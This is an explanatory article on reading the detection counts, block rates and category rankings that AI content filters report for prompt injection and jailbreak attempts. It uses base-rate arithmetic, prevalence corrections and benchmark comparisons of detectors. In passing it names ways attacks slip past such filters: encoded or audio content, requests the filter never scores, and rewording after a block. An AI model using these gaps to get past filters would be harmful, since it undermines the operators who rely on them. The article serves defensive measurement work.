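# Reading detection counts from AI content filters when the missed attacks are unknown

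## What an AI content filter counts, and what it cannot count

An AI content filter is software that inspects the text, files or images entering or leaving an AI system and flags or blocks what it classifies as harmful. A company that offers customers or staff a chatbot built on a large language model often runs one check on the prompt and another on the response. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM offer such filters within their cloud services, and Cisco, Cloudflare and Netskope offer them as security products. The filters also count what they detect, and operators and vendors publish the results in dashboards and threat reports, with figures such as the number of attacks detected in a month, the share blocked and the most common type.

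Detection counts include only what the filter caught. They depend on the filter's sensitivity as well as on what attackers did, so they can change even when the number of attacks does not.

Prompt injection is text written to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. It is "indirect" when the attacker hides the text in a web page, email or document that the system later reads. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, the guide to Google's own filter, defines jailbreaking as getting round the safety rules built into the model so that it produces material it would otherwise refuse to. The person typing is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but may be the victim of an indirect injection.

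### Score, threshold, action

A filter's detector decides whether to flag an item, using fixed rules, a trained classifier, or both. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cisco system that uses both. Analysts can quickly write and release a rule for a newly discovered attack. Classifiers are better at catching reworded attacks but take longer to update, and they often misclassify attacks unlike those in their training data.

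A classifier scores each item and flags those that reach a threshold chosen by the operator. On the scale from 0 to 1 in IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content*, a threshold of 0.1 or 0.2 catches more harmful content but also flags more safe content. At 0.8 or 0.9, the filter misses more harmful content, but a larger share of what it flags is harmful. No threshold is correct in itself, because each one trades missed harmful content against false flags.

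Vendors label this threshold in incompatible ways. Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* describes a scale from 1 to 99 on which a low score means a probable attack, so blocking everything under 50 is stricter than blocking everything under 20. Google's "High" setting flags only near-certain violations, but AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that a filter strength of "HIGH" blocks content even when the detector's confidence is low. Two operators who both say they run their filter "on high" may therefore be using one product's most lenient setting and another's strictest.

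Customers choose what a filter does after it flags an item, so a detected attack may not have been blocked. Google's Model Armor can "inspect only", which logs the item and lets it through, or "inspect and block", and Google advises new customers to start with "inspect only". Cloudflare's customers can also present the sender with a challenge. Amazon's filter has a detect mode, and the AWS page includes a sample record from it in which the filter detected violent content and took no action. Another Amazon service, described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, only returns scores, and the customer decides what to block.

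### The four outcomes

Each item a filter inspects is either an attack or harmless, and the filter either flags it or does not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a filter inspects 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are attacks, and flags 60% of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | 600 caught attacks | 400 misses | 1,000 |
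| Harmless requests | 999 false alarms | 998,001 correct passes | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,599 | 998,401 | 1,000,000 |

Four rates come out of the table:

- Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real attacks that the detector flags: 600 of 1,000, or 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags: 999 of 999,000, or 0.1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are attacks: 600 of 1,599, or about 38%.
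- Prevalence is the share of all items that really are attacks, detected or not: 1,000 of 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

All four need ground truth, meaning a trustworthy label showing whether each item is an attack. The example has these labels because it is invented, but an operator has only the bottom row of the table.

It may seem odd that a detector with a false positive rate of one in a thousand should be wrong in most of its flags. The reason is that harmless requests outnumber attacks by 999 to 1, so a tiny share of them still exceeds a large share of the attacks. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, write the relation out:

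precision = (prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

With the example's numbers, precision is 0.0006 ÷ (0.0006 + 0.000999), or 38%. On a test set where half the items were attacks, the same detector at the same threshold would have a precision of 99.8%. Real test sets look much more like the second case. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. When they recalculated the precision of one of their own detectors at an attack rate of 2%, they got 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every true one.

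*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, calculates precision at the example's ratio of 999 harmless items to each attack. Two of its detectors had scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and sensitivity, on a test set that was about half attacks. At 999 to 1, their precision fell to 0.070 and 0.038. The example's 38% precision is generous because it assumes a low false positive rate. The better of those two detectors flagged about 1.2% of ordinary harmless test items, twelve times the example's rate. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of such detectors, compares them at a false positive rate of 1% because a filter that screens every tool output processes far more harmless items than attacks. Even at that rate, the example filter would raise 9,990 false alarms while catching 600 attacks.

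Axelsson (1999) applied this argument to software that looks for break-ins in computer logs, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. He assumed 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real.

### Why the misses leave no trace

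The dashboard in the example shows 1,599 flagged items. It can't show the 400 attacks that got through, because to count them the filter would have had to recognize them as attacks, and then it would have flagged them.

The products' own counters do not include missed attacks. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists one counter for requests and another for requests in which the filter intervened, but none for misses. All the charts in Netskope's *AI Guardrails Dashboard* draw on a collection of alerts, so they omit items that raised no alert. By default, Model Armor discards the content it has analysed, whether or not it flagged that content.

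An operator can usually get more than counts. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, a customer can turn on a log of every screening operation that includes the prompt, the response and the filter's result. This would preserve the text of the 400 missed attacks, which would help anyone who later looked for them. But each entry records the filter's result, not whether it was correct, so the log would not distinguish the 400 misses from the 998,001 correct passes.

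When attacks are rare, nearly all unflagged requests are harmless, whatever the filter's detection rate. In the example, 99.96% of unflagged requests are harmless. If the detector caught no attacks but raised the same false alarms, the figure would be 99.90%. Axelsson noticed the same thing in his formula for the absence of an alarm. An operator who glances through the unflagged traffic and finds nothing wrong has learned almost nothing about the filter.

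Some attacks escape because the detector never examined them properly. Model Armor assesses each prompt and response separately, without the rest of the conversation, and it does not decode encoded text or handle audio or video. According to Cloudflare's reference entry *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request. That value lies beyond the "normal" end of the scale, so a rule that blocks low scores will let the request pass.

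### The figures that get published

The simplest figure is the raw count, which appears as "interactions flagged" on Google Cloud's dashboard and as "Total Prompt/Response Detected" on Netskope's. False alarms can push this count above the true number of attacks, so it is unsafe to treat it as a minimum, as people tend to do because filters miss some attacks. In the example, the count is 1,599 although there were only 1,000 attacks, because false alarms outnumber misses. In Netskope's sample data, the keywords that most often triggered a detection include "green" and "blue", which Netskope itself treats as a hint that a keyword list needs refining.

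The flag rate is the number of flagged items divided by the number of items inspected, or 0.16% in the example. It makes busy and quiet months comparable, but it still combines caught attacks with false alarms, so it depends on prevalence, sensitivity and the false positive rate.

A category share is one kind of attack as a percentage of all detected attacks. Netskope shows these shares as rectangles of different sizes, with labels such as weapons, hate speech, and prompt injection and jailbreaking. Microsoft's monitoring page for its Azure OpenAI service breaks blocked requests down into hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The shares depend on the thresholds, which operators can set separately for each category. Google suggests starting with hate speech and harassment at "High" and prompt injection at "Medium". An operator who follows that advice will log borderline injection attempts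 but not equally borderline harassment, so injection's share will be larger than it would be if both thresholds were the same.

Netskope offers three explanations for a count that rises over time: wider use of AI in the organisation, new policy triggers, and emerging attack patterns. Only the last is about attackers. A new version of the detector can also change the count while the traffic stays the same, so Swanda and colleagues compare the flag rates of the old and new versions before they release an update.

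### Three meanings of "block rate"

The block rate is the figure most likely to mislead, because people use the term for three different fractions.

One measure is the blocked share of all traffic, which Microsoft's dashboard charts as a block rate beside the total of blocked requests. If the example filter blocks everything it flags, the rate is 1,599 in 1,000,000, or 0.16%. A low rate can mean that few people are attacking or that the detector misses many attacks, and you can't tell which from the rate alone.

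The blocked share of detections is Netskope's "Total Blocked" divided by its total detected. In the example this is 1,599 of 1,599, or 100%, and it would be 100% for any filter set to block everything it flags. Suppose the operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, and sensitivity falls to 30% and the false positive rate to 0.01%. The filter now flags 300 attacks and about 100 harmless requests, and blocks all of them. The dashboard still shows 100% of detected attacks blocked, while 700 of the 1,000 real attacks reach the model. Netskope calls the blocked total "a core policy efficacy metric", but its page also explains that a high blocked count relative to detections is a sign of active enforcement rather than monitoring. The second reading is correct, because the fraction reflects how the operator configured the filter.

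Microsoft also publishes metrics for the volume sent for a safety check, the harmful volume detected and the volume blocked. For the example filter, the blocked volume is 0.16% of the volume sent and 100% of the harmful volume detected, and a reader could call either figure the block rate.

The remaining meaning of "block rate" is the share of a set of known test attacks that the filter blocks. Because the tester supplies the attacks, this is the only one of the three fractions that estimates sensitivity, and it does so for the attacks in the set. One of Shire and Kim's detectors caught 99.9% of test attacks phrased in medical vocabulary and, averaged over five training runs, 43.5% of those phrased in programming vocabulary. A vendor could truthfully report either number as that detector's block rate, or almost anything in between, by choosing the mixture of attacks. The tester also has to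 choose a threshold. If it is lower than the one customers run, the published rate describes a stricter filter than theirs.

All three fractions also require an agreed definition of blocking. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) studies a filter for AI systems that connect to outside tools. The filter could refer an item to a human reviewer instead of deciding. In one test run, its sensitivity was 94.77% and its false positive rate 11.70% if referrals count as detections, but 0.80% and 1.51% if they do not. Neither pair of figures shows that the filter referred 68.5% of all traffic to a reviewer.

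## What the counts alone can and cannot establish

A filter's dashboard adds caught attacks and false alarms together, and the sum follows a simple rule. If the filter inspects N items, the caught attacks number N × prevalence × sensitivity, and the false alarms number N × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Adding the two and dividing by N gives an identity:

flag rate = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

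Epidemiologists use the same identity for medical tests, with infected people in place of attacks. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues derive it in one line from the rules of probability in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. In the running example, it gives a flag rate of 0.001 × 0.6 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001599, or 1,599 flags in 1,000,000 requests.

The operator's dashboard supplies the left side of the identity. The right side contains three quantities that the operator cannot see, and one equation cannot fix three unknowns. Very different months therefore produce the same dashboard:

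| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Real attacks | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 666 | 600 | 66 | 999 | 1,599 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 999 | 1,599 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 3,010 | 602 | 2,408 | 997 | 1,599 |
| any | 0.16% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,599 | 1,599 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the estimated number of attacks varies by a factor of 4.5 depending on the assumed sensitivity. If the false positive rate is 0.16% instead, false positives alone could account for all the flags.

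The count can rule out some error rates. The flag rate is a weighted average of the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so it must lie between them. If the detector flags attacks more readily than harmless requests, its false positive rate on this traffic cannot be higher than the flag rate of 0.16%. An operator who had planned to assume a rate of 1%, because someone tested the detector at that setting, can tell from the dashboard that 1% is too high here. Edwards and colleagues recommend the general form of this check, which is to discard any pair of error rates that implies a prevalence below 0% or above 100%.

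### Solving for prevalence

Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), called the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is and gave the adjustment. It is the identity turned round. Subtract the false positive rate from both sides, then divide by what multiplies prevalence:

prevalence = (flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

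In the example this is 0.000599 ÷ 0.599 = 0.001, which recovers the 1,000 attacks.

The raw flag rate can be higher or lower than the true attack rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers and derives the point where the error changes direction. The raw rate is correct only when prevalence equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For the example filter, that is 0.001 ÷ 0.401, or about 0.25%. With 1,000 attacks in a million requests, prevalence is below this point, and the filter's 1,599 flags overstate the number of attacks. With 4,000 attacks, prevalence would be above it, and the filter's 3,396 flags would be too few. An operator therefore already needs a rough idea of the number of attacks to know whether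 the count is too high or too low.

When attacks are rare, the correction is also very sensitive to the false positive rate. With 1,599 flags and a sensitivity of 60%, a false positive rate of 0.08% gives an estimate of 1,333 attacks, while a rate of 0.15% gives 165. Because the numerator is a small difference between two numbers of similar size, each extra 0.01 percentage points on the false positive rate lowers the estimate by about 167 attacks. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate less. For example, using 50% instead of 60% raises it from 1,000 to 1,200.

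Few operators know their false positive rate to that precision. In a test on 1,000 harmless items, a detector would raise on average 0.8 false alarms at the lower rate and 1.5 at the higher, so the results would hardly distinguish the two. Even a test with no false alarms leaves the rate uncertain. *Missing data as data* gives the "rule of three": if something never happens in n trials, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless items may still have a false positive rate of 0.1%. The example's 1,599 flags correspond to 2,665 attacks if the false positive rate is 0, and to 1,000 if it is 0.1%.

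This problem affected a well-known survey early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers in Santa Clara, California, gave antibody tests to 3,330 people and got 50 positives, or 1.5%. They had also tried the test on 401 samples known to be negative, and 2 came up positive, which suggests a false positive rate of 0.5%. But with so few samples, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 1.8%. Toulis (2020), in *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests*, points out that a rate of 1.5% would produce about 50 positives among 3,330 people even if none had ever been infected. Toulis kept every combination of prevalence, true positive rate and false positive rate that was compatible with the data. For the Californian studies, this left any prevalence from 0% to 2% possible. If the false positive rate was close to 0.5%, the range narrowed to between 0.7% and 1.5%.

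A New York study that Toulis analysed by the same method gave a much firmer answer, between 13% and 17%, since the positives far outnumbered any plausible number of false alarms. Most filters' counts are harder to interpret than the Santa Clara survey's, because attacks usually make up a much smaller share of their traffic than infections did of that sample.

Edwards and colleagues work through a smaller case, in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) in an East African health study tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier validation study, the test had a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 3.1%. Correcting for these errors cut the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. About four fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, which was calculated from one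 error among only 32 people known to be uninfected.

The correction divides by the detector's sensitivity minus its false positive rate. If a detector flags attacks and harmless items at the same rate, this denominator is zero and the correction fails, because the flag rate would be the same at any prevalence. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) have to exclude this case from their analysis of the correction in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Near this case, the estimates become erratic. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected estimate grows with one over the square of the denominator. A filter's false positive rate is tiny, so its denominator is nearly equal to its sensitivity. At the same flag rate, the standard error would therefore be about twice as large for a detector with 30% sensitivity as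 for one with 60%.

The correction is still useful, but it requires error rates measured on the operator's own traffic. Operators who sample and label their traffic use it this way.

### When the filter flags nothing

If the dashboard shows no flags for a month, the numerator of the correction is zero minus the false positive rate, which is negative unless that rate is also zero. If the rate is zero, the formula estimates zero attacks whether the sensitivity is 90% or 2%, because it scales up the number of attacks the detector caught, which is zero.

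Vets who want to show that a country's cattle are free of an infection have the same difficulty. They choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely they would be to find no positive animals if the infection were present at that level. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the method and its limits. Proving freedom would require testing every animal with a perfect test, so the method gives only a degree of confidence, which depends on the chosen prevalence and the sensitivity of the test.

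If a filter has no false alarms and flags nothing in 1,000,000 requests, the rule of three implies that detectable attacks probably arrived at a rate of no more than 3 per million. Dividing that limit by the filter's sensitivity gives the limit for all attacks, which is 5 per million at a sensitivity of 60%, 15 at 20%, and 300 at 1%. At a sensitivity of zero there is no limit. The recent Nigerian polio study *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* uses the same method, with a modelled sensitivity for the surveillance system. It assumes that follow-up tests remove every false positive. The researchers had no firm evidence for the lowest prevalence at which the virus would keep spreading, so they chose a cautious value on practical grounds and also tried others.

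This calculation suits cattle and polio better than attacks on AI systems because it treats every attack as a separate chance to be caught. But attackers copy one another, and one person can send the same text 10,000 times. A detector that misses that text once will usually miss it every time, so the 10,000 attacks amount to a single chance. A month without flags is therefore weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

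### An upper bound from a minimum sensitivity

An operator who doesn't know a filter's sensitivity may still be willing to assume a minimum value for it. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, uses this kind of assumption to bound Covid-19 prevalence. He assumed that the virus tests had a sensitivity between 70% and 95%, a range the medical literature supported at the time. Dividing the share of positive tests by the highest sensitivity gives the lowest possible infection rate among the people tested, and dividing by the lowest sensitivity gives the highest. If the test also produces false positives, the Rogan–Gladen formula replaces this division.

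If an operator is sure that the example filter catches between 20% and 90% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 1,599 flags mean there were between 666 and 3,010 attacks. If the operator doesn't know the false positive rate, the lower limit falls to zero, because all the flags could be false alarms. The upper limit rises to 1,599 ÷ 0.2 = 7,995 attacks, which is the total if every flag was a caught attack and the filter caught only 20% of attacks.

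Reviewing the flagged items restores the lower limit. If a person checks all 1,599 and confirms 600, at least 600 attacks occurred, and the total is 600 divided by the sensitivity. The review removes the need to know the false positive rate but doesn't reveal the sensitivity. Medical testing has the same problem. Walter, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*, notes that estimating a test's sensitivity usually requires independent confirmation of everyone's disease status, but in practice the confirming test usually goes only to people who tested positive.

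Stoye's limits also account for untested people. Without further assumptions, any number of them might be infected, so the upper limit counts them all. The same applies to requests that never reach a filter's detector. If another 10,000 requests bypassed the example filter, the upper limit would rise by 10,000, far more than all the uncertainty about sensitivity added. Stoye narrows his range by assuming that infected people were at least as likely to get tested as uninfected people, which is reasonable when people with symptoms seek tests. For a filter, it is more plausible that attacks are less likely than harmless requests to reach the detector, because someone who knows that the filter does not read audio has a reason to put the attack in an audio file.

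A worse weakness of the method is that sensitivity is an average over all the attacks that arrive. In the example, the filter catches 600 of 1,000 attacks. If another 5,000 arrive with instructions in an encoding the filter does not decode, it catches none of them. The dashboard still shows 1,599 flags, but there are now 6,000 attacks and overall sensitivity has fallen to 10%. An operator who assumed a sensitivity of at least 20% would calculate an upper limit of about 3,000 attacks, half the true number. The flag count would still be 1,599 if there were 500,000 encoded attacks.

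If the detector never catches a certain kind of attack, those attacks add nothing to the count however many there are, so the count cannot put an upper bound on their number. Assuming a minimum sensitivity therefore means assuming that such attacks are not a large share of all attacks, including those that use techniques the operator has never heard of.

### Why the count rises and falls

One could hope that trends are safer than levels. If the filter always misses the same share of attacks, the count will be wrong by a constant factor and its movements will still be right. That depends on the share staying the same. With false positives set aside, the number of detections is

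detections = volume × prevalence × sensitivity

and the proportional change in detections is the product of the changes in the three factors.

Suppose an operator's traffic grows by 20%, from 1,000,000 requests to 1,200,000, and an update raises the detector's sensitivity from 40% to 60%. The prevalence of attacks stays at 0.1%. Detections rise from 400 to 720, an increase of 80%, because 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8. A headline about an 80% surge in attacks would be wrong, since the number of attacks grew by only 20%, in line with traffic.

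Detections can also fall while attacks rise. If attacks rise from 1,000 to 1,500 while attackers learn new wordings and sensitivity drops from 60% to 30%, detections fall 25%, from 600 to 450, and successful evasions rise from 400 to 1,050. If the dashboard also includes the example's false alarms, the total falls only 9%, from 1,599 to about 1,450. False alarms barely change from month to month, so including them makes the count move less without making its direction more reliable.

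Dividing the count by volume gives a flag rate, which is the product of prevalence and sensitivity, two factors that are hard to separate. A detector with 60% sensitivity catches 600 of 1,000 attacks. If half of the attackers give up, it catches 300 of the remaining 500. If they all stay but half of those it would have caught find a wording that gets through, it catches 300 of 1,000. Deterrence and evasion produce the same count, but 200 attacks get through in the first case and 700 in the second.

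Other kinds of enforcement have the same ambiguity. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections on public transport, explains that uniformed inspectors discourage some passengers from travelling without a ticket, while others without tickets see the uniforms and avoid the inspectors. It cites Egu and Bonnel's warning that records from visible inspections may therefore underestimate fare evasion. Plain-clothes inspectors are harder to avoid but deter fewer people. A filter that answers a blocked prompt with an error message is like a uniformed inspector, because the sender learns at once that the wording failed and can try another.

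Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, faced this problem when they studied Queensland's July 2022 increase in speeding penalties, because their data cover only detected offences. The drivers caught by mobile cameras had different characteristics before and after the reform, partly because car owners named someone else as the driver more often where penalty points had risen. The rest of the difference might have reflected changes in how the police used the cameras or drivers getting better at avoiding them. Gauriot and Wisniewska therefore estimated the effect on reoffending from fixed cameras only, where they found no sign that enforcement had changed. Among drivers caught 11 or 12 km/h over the limit, whose fines and points both rose, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, which they could attribute to the penalties.

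A filter operator would need the equivalent of the fixed camera, a detector that stays the same and that attackers do not learn to avoid. Freezing the software meets only the first condition, because an unchanged detector loses sensitivity as attackers find out what it misses. A detector that the vendor keeps updating may gain or lose sensitivity.

Evasion can also raise the count for a while. An attacker whose twentieth wording succeeds after nineteen are blocked adds nineteen detections and one miss to the month. The higher count can make the filter look effective even though the attacker succeeded. Because the count measures attempts, it gives little indication of how many people made them.

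Correcting each month's figure does not help if the operator uses the same error rates throughout. When attacks rose from 1,000 to 1,500, dividing both months' detections by the old sensitivity of 60% gives 1,000 and then 750, which wrongly shows a fall. Fiedler found the same problem when he used language models to grade two models' answers to biology questions and corrected both scores with one set of error rates. The graders were much better at judging one model's answers than the other's, and one comparison came out clearly negative when the true difference was positive.

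An operator can still tell whether attacks rose or fell, but only if the count changes by a larger factor than the sensitivity could have. If the sensitivity was between 30% and 60% in both months, it can have changed by at most a factor of two. A 25% fall in detections is then consistent with anything from a 62.5% fall in attacks to a 50% rise. But if detections fell by 75%, attacks must have fallen by at least half, because the sensitivity could at most have halved.

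### Why the most common detection may not be the most common attack

Detection counts alone can't establish which kinds of attack are most common, just as they can't establish trends from month to month, because the share of attacks caught can vary. If a detector catches 90% of 500 attacks of kind A and 10% of 2,000 attacks of kind B, it records 450 detections of A and 200 of B. A report based on these counts would rank A first, with 69% of detections, even though B makes up 80% of the attacks.

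In the example, B is four times as common as A, but A is nine times as easy to catch, so A leads in detections by 450 to 200, or 2.25 to 1. A less common kind of attack leads in detections when the ratio of the two sensitivities is greater than the ratio of the two numbers of attacks. Readers of a published ranking don't have the numbers of attacks, but they can work out how large a difference in sensitivity would reverse the ranking. Here, B is really the more common if the detector is more than 2.25 times as good at catching A as B. Most plausible differences in sensitivity are too small to reverse a lead of 20 to 1, but almost any could reverse a lead of 1.2 to 1.

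Detection rates do sometimes differ by as much as is needed here. The detector in Shire and Kim's benchmark whose results depended so heavily on vocabulary was 2.3 times as likely to catch attacks written in medical terms as attacks written in programming terms, although the two sets differed only in wording. That difference is just enough to reverse a lead of 2.25 to 1.

*Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, a set of estimates from 2011, gives a real example from public health. It separates the *E. coli* strains that produce Shiga toxin into O157 and all the others. Laboratories confirmed 3,704 cases of O157 a year and 1,579 of the others, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. But doctors and laboratories miss the other types far more often. To allow for missed diagnoses, the paper multiplies the confirmed O157 cases by 26.1 and the others by 106.8, which is 4.1 times as much. After adjusting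 for travel and for infections that did not come from food, it estimates 63,153 illnesses from O157 and 112,752 from the others.

The order of the two kinds reversed, as expected under the condition, because 4.1 is greater than 2.3. The 90% intervals are wide, from about 18,000 to 150,000 for O157 and from about 11,000 to 287,000 for the others, so the true order is uncertain. The estimates do show that the laboratory ranking was no guide to the true order. The multipliers also had to come from outside the laboratory counts, and vendors that rank attacks by detections seldom publish equivalent multipliers.

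False alarms can change a ranking even when the detector is equally sensitive to every category. If a third category has a broad rule that wrongly flags 0.05% of 1,000,000 requests, it will produce about 500 flags and rank above A, even if nobody attempted an attack of that kind. Kinds of attack that the detector never catches do not appear in the ranking, so the percentages add up to 100 without them.

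### Herley's argument and how far it applies

Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that, in security generally, one successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. A system without incidents might be safe or might only have gone without one so far. This is because a claim that an attack will happen, with no date given, can come true but can never turn out false. For example, Herley had used a six-character password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but that record does not refute someone who says an attacker will guess it one day.

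He argues that to refute the claim that a system is insecure without some measure, one would have to find a secure system that lacks it, and nobody can observe that a system is secure. New attacks can therefore give a reason to add a defence, but no observation gives a reason to remove one. As a result, defences accumulate, with no evidence for ranking them.

If a filter rule against an old jailbreak has not fired for a year, attackers may have abandoned the technique or reworded it so that the rule no longer matches. The count is zero in either case, so it alone doesn't justify deleting the rule or trusting it.

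A high count does not show whether the filter is needed either. Some of the 600 attacks that the example filter caught would have failed anyway because the model behind it would have refused. Herley uses lifeboats to illustrate this, since passengers on ships with and without them have the same experience until a ship sinks. The proper test would compare outcomes with and without the filter, but he warns that such tests are expensive when attacks are rare. If one user in a million falls victim to an attack each year, showing that a defence helps would probably require watching millions of users for several years.

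Detection counts are weaker evidence than the kind Herley considered. He assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it happens, so a single one is enough to show that a system is insecure. A filter's misses go unrecognised, so an operator with only the counts can show neither that the filter is working nor that it is failing. Evidence of failure has to come from elsewhere, such as a user's complaint or a researcher's report.

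His argument concerns claims about an open-ended future, though, and he makes an exception for claims that state a period. "Fewer than 2,000 of last June's 1,000,000 requests were attacks" is about a finite set of items that have already arrived, so it is either true or false now. An operator who kept the text of the requests could label a random sample of them and might find that the statement is false. The cost of labelling and disagreement about what counts as an attack are practical obstacles, not logical ones.

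Claims about the detector itself can also be tested. For example, an afternoon's test can disprove the claim that a filter, at the threshold customers use, flags at least 95% of a particular set of 5,000 attacks. Herley accepts this, since anyone can observe whether a system meets a stated goal. Researchers also use such tests to find that detectors differ, often widely, on the same attacks.

He would object that a filter can meet the goal and still be unsafe, because an attacker can use an attack that isn't on the list. He is right, and this limits how useful the 95% is in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Edwards and colleagues require error rates that carry over from the validation study to the population of interest. A rate measured on last year's published jailbreaks carries over to live traffic only to the extent that attackers still use those jailbreaks, and attackers who can see what a filter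 blocks have good reason to switch to something else.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts that no method is guaranteed to find the truth about security. It proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, the way Popper thought scientific theories develop and Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do. A filter vendor following this approach would add each discovered miss to the test set and publish the new detection rate with its date. The rate would then describe the attacks known at that time. If reviewers confirm 600 caught attacks, all of kinds in the test set, and the 95% detection rate holds for live traffic, then about 632 attacks of those kinds arrived. That estimate would be the same if the filter had also missed 5,000 encoded attacks of a kind not in the test set.

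## How much detectors differ when tested side by side

The estimate of 632 attacks is right only if a detection rate measured on a test set also holds for live traffic. Tests that run several detectors on the same items show how often such rates fail to carry over. In some tests, researchers plant the attacks, so they know every label and can measure sensitivity. In others, they run the detectors on a live public collection where nobody knows which items are malicious, so they can measure only how much the detectors agree.

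### Fifteen detectors on three benchmarks

The October 2026 study *Passing the Test You Trained On* compares fifteen downloadable prompt injection detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates an AI assistant that reads email, calendars, bank records and chat messages. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The study's author planted the τ-bench attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write.

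For the two simulations, the author ran the same tool calls twice, once in a clean environment and once with an attack planted, and labelled an output as an attack if it differed between the runs. A simpler method, searching the outputs for the attack text, had failed because AgentDojo reformats long text, so every output containing one common attack was labelled "harmless". A detector that caught those attacks would have seemed to raise false alarms.

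The author then set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of a benchmark's harmless items. At that setting, five of the detectors caught these shares of the attacks:

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
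| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

PIGuard ranked first of the fifteen detectors on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. It was 0.28 between the two simulations, which could be chance with so few detectors. The percentages also slightly overstate the detectors' performance, because the author chose each threshold after seeing the detector's scores on the harmless test items, and an operator has to choose one in advance.

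A detector's results depend on its threshold as much as on the benchmark. At its default setting, PIGuard caught 73% of the AgentDojo attacks, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs. It gave the maximum score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. Raising the threshold until false alarms fell to 1% also removed nearly all the correct detections.

False positive rates carried over better. A detector's false positive rank on one simulation predicted its rank on the other fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. But false positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on the simulations. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 30% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs and 67% of τ-bench's. An operator who used the web-page rate to correct a detection count would mistake almost all of the flags on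 those harmless outputs for attacks.

### What the detectors had trained on

PIGuard leads on BIPIA because it was trained on part of the benchmark. Its published training data includes 1,116 BIPIA items and 65 of the 75 text attacks in the half of BIPIA meant for training. It includes none of the attacks in the test half, which produced the 95% figure, so the developers followed normal practice. But both halves come from the same generator and place attacks in the same kinds of email and table, so the score measures how well PIGuard handles material similar to its training data.

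PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks the author planted in τ-bench, but only as short stand-alone prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried one of those 53 attacks and 55.8% of the outputs that carried one of the other nine. Training on an attack's wording gave no advantage once that wording appeared inside a product record.

The Horizon-Labs detector led both simulations, although the author found none of the benchmark attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, the same form as the test items. Only two detectors had enough public training data for this check, which finds only exact copies.

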